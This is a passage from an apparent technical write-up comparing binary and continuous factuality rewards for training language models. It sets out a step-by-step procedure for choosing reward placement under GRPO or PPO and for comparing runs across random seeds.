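The two rewards score almost the same, and on the smaller Qwen models neither does much better than no training. F1 doesn't reward relevance, so it wouldn't reflect the damage to answer quality that Chen, Asai and colleagues saw with VeriScore. It also gives shorter answers a lower score if they contain fewer supported claims. The results therefore don't contradict the AlpacaEval comparison, but they weaken the claim that a binary reward makes long answers much more factual than a continuous one does.

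*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retested five methods, but Binary RAR was not among them. In that comparison, the continuous reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 18 points. This is further evidence that developers should measure other skills whenever they train on a factuality reward.

### A decision procedure

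The first step, which needs no training, is to sample eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the untrained model, check them, and count the groups in which all eight get the same all-or-nothing score. Those groups provide no learning signal for GRPO. If each answer contains twenty claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, about 3% of groups provide no signal. If the chance is 80%, about 91% provide none. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support a text, describes the same loss of signal for any output with several required parts when the model can rarely get all of them right.

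1. If most groups contain both passing and failing answers, start with an all-or-nothing score and a KL penalty. It is the cheapest to compute and gives no bonus for filler. Check that the model does not become terse or decline questions it could answer.

2. If nearly every answer fails, score the claims separately, with a fixed penalty for false ones and credit only for relevant ones, but still give the total once per response. Groups in which every answer contains an error then still teach the model something, which can remove the need for dense rewards.

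3. If training uses PPO or another method with returns-to-go, and the answers are long, place each claim's score on its last token, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Under GRPO with one advantage per response, this step makes no difference.

4. Use direct token credit if the model works from a supplied document, its errors are confined to a few words, and the checker locates those words reliably. Keep a response-level reward alongside it and begin with a small weight. If the model answers from memory, direct credit can miss the earlier decision to state a fact it doesn't know.

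5. If the dense scores come from a judge of intermediate steps and do not add up to the intended score, use them only to get training started, then fade them out. Zhao, Cao and Hu's film-trailer model did best with this schedule, and PURE's step scores were stable for longer when the researchers also rewarded correct final answers.

The first training comparison should change only the placement of the reward. With PPO, one set of runs should give the sum of the claim rewards at the end of the response, and the other should give each claim's reward at the end of that claim. With GRPO, one set should train on the claim total alone, and the other should add the extra token credits at two or three weights. Both sets should use the same checker, prompts and random seeds, and the developer should compare them at equal training time. The developer should also try the sparse version with a higher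 learning rate, since slow learning may be its only disadvantage.

One run of each version is not enough to compare them. Singh and colleagues saw a gain from prompt selection on Qwen3-1.7B with six seeds, but the gain did not reappear with eighteen new seeds. The developer should keep the sparse reward if the dense version's lead on a held-out checker is no larger than the variation between seeds, or if the dense version gives less relevant answers or gets worse at other tasks.
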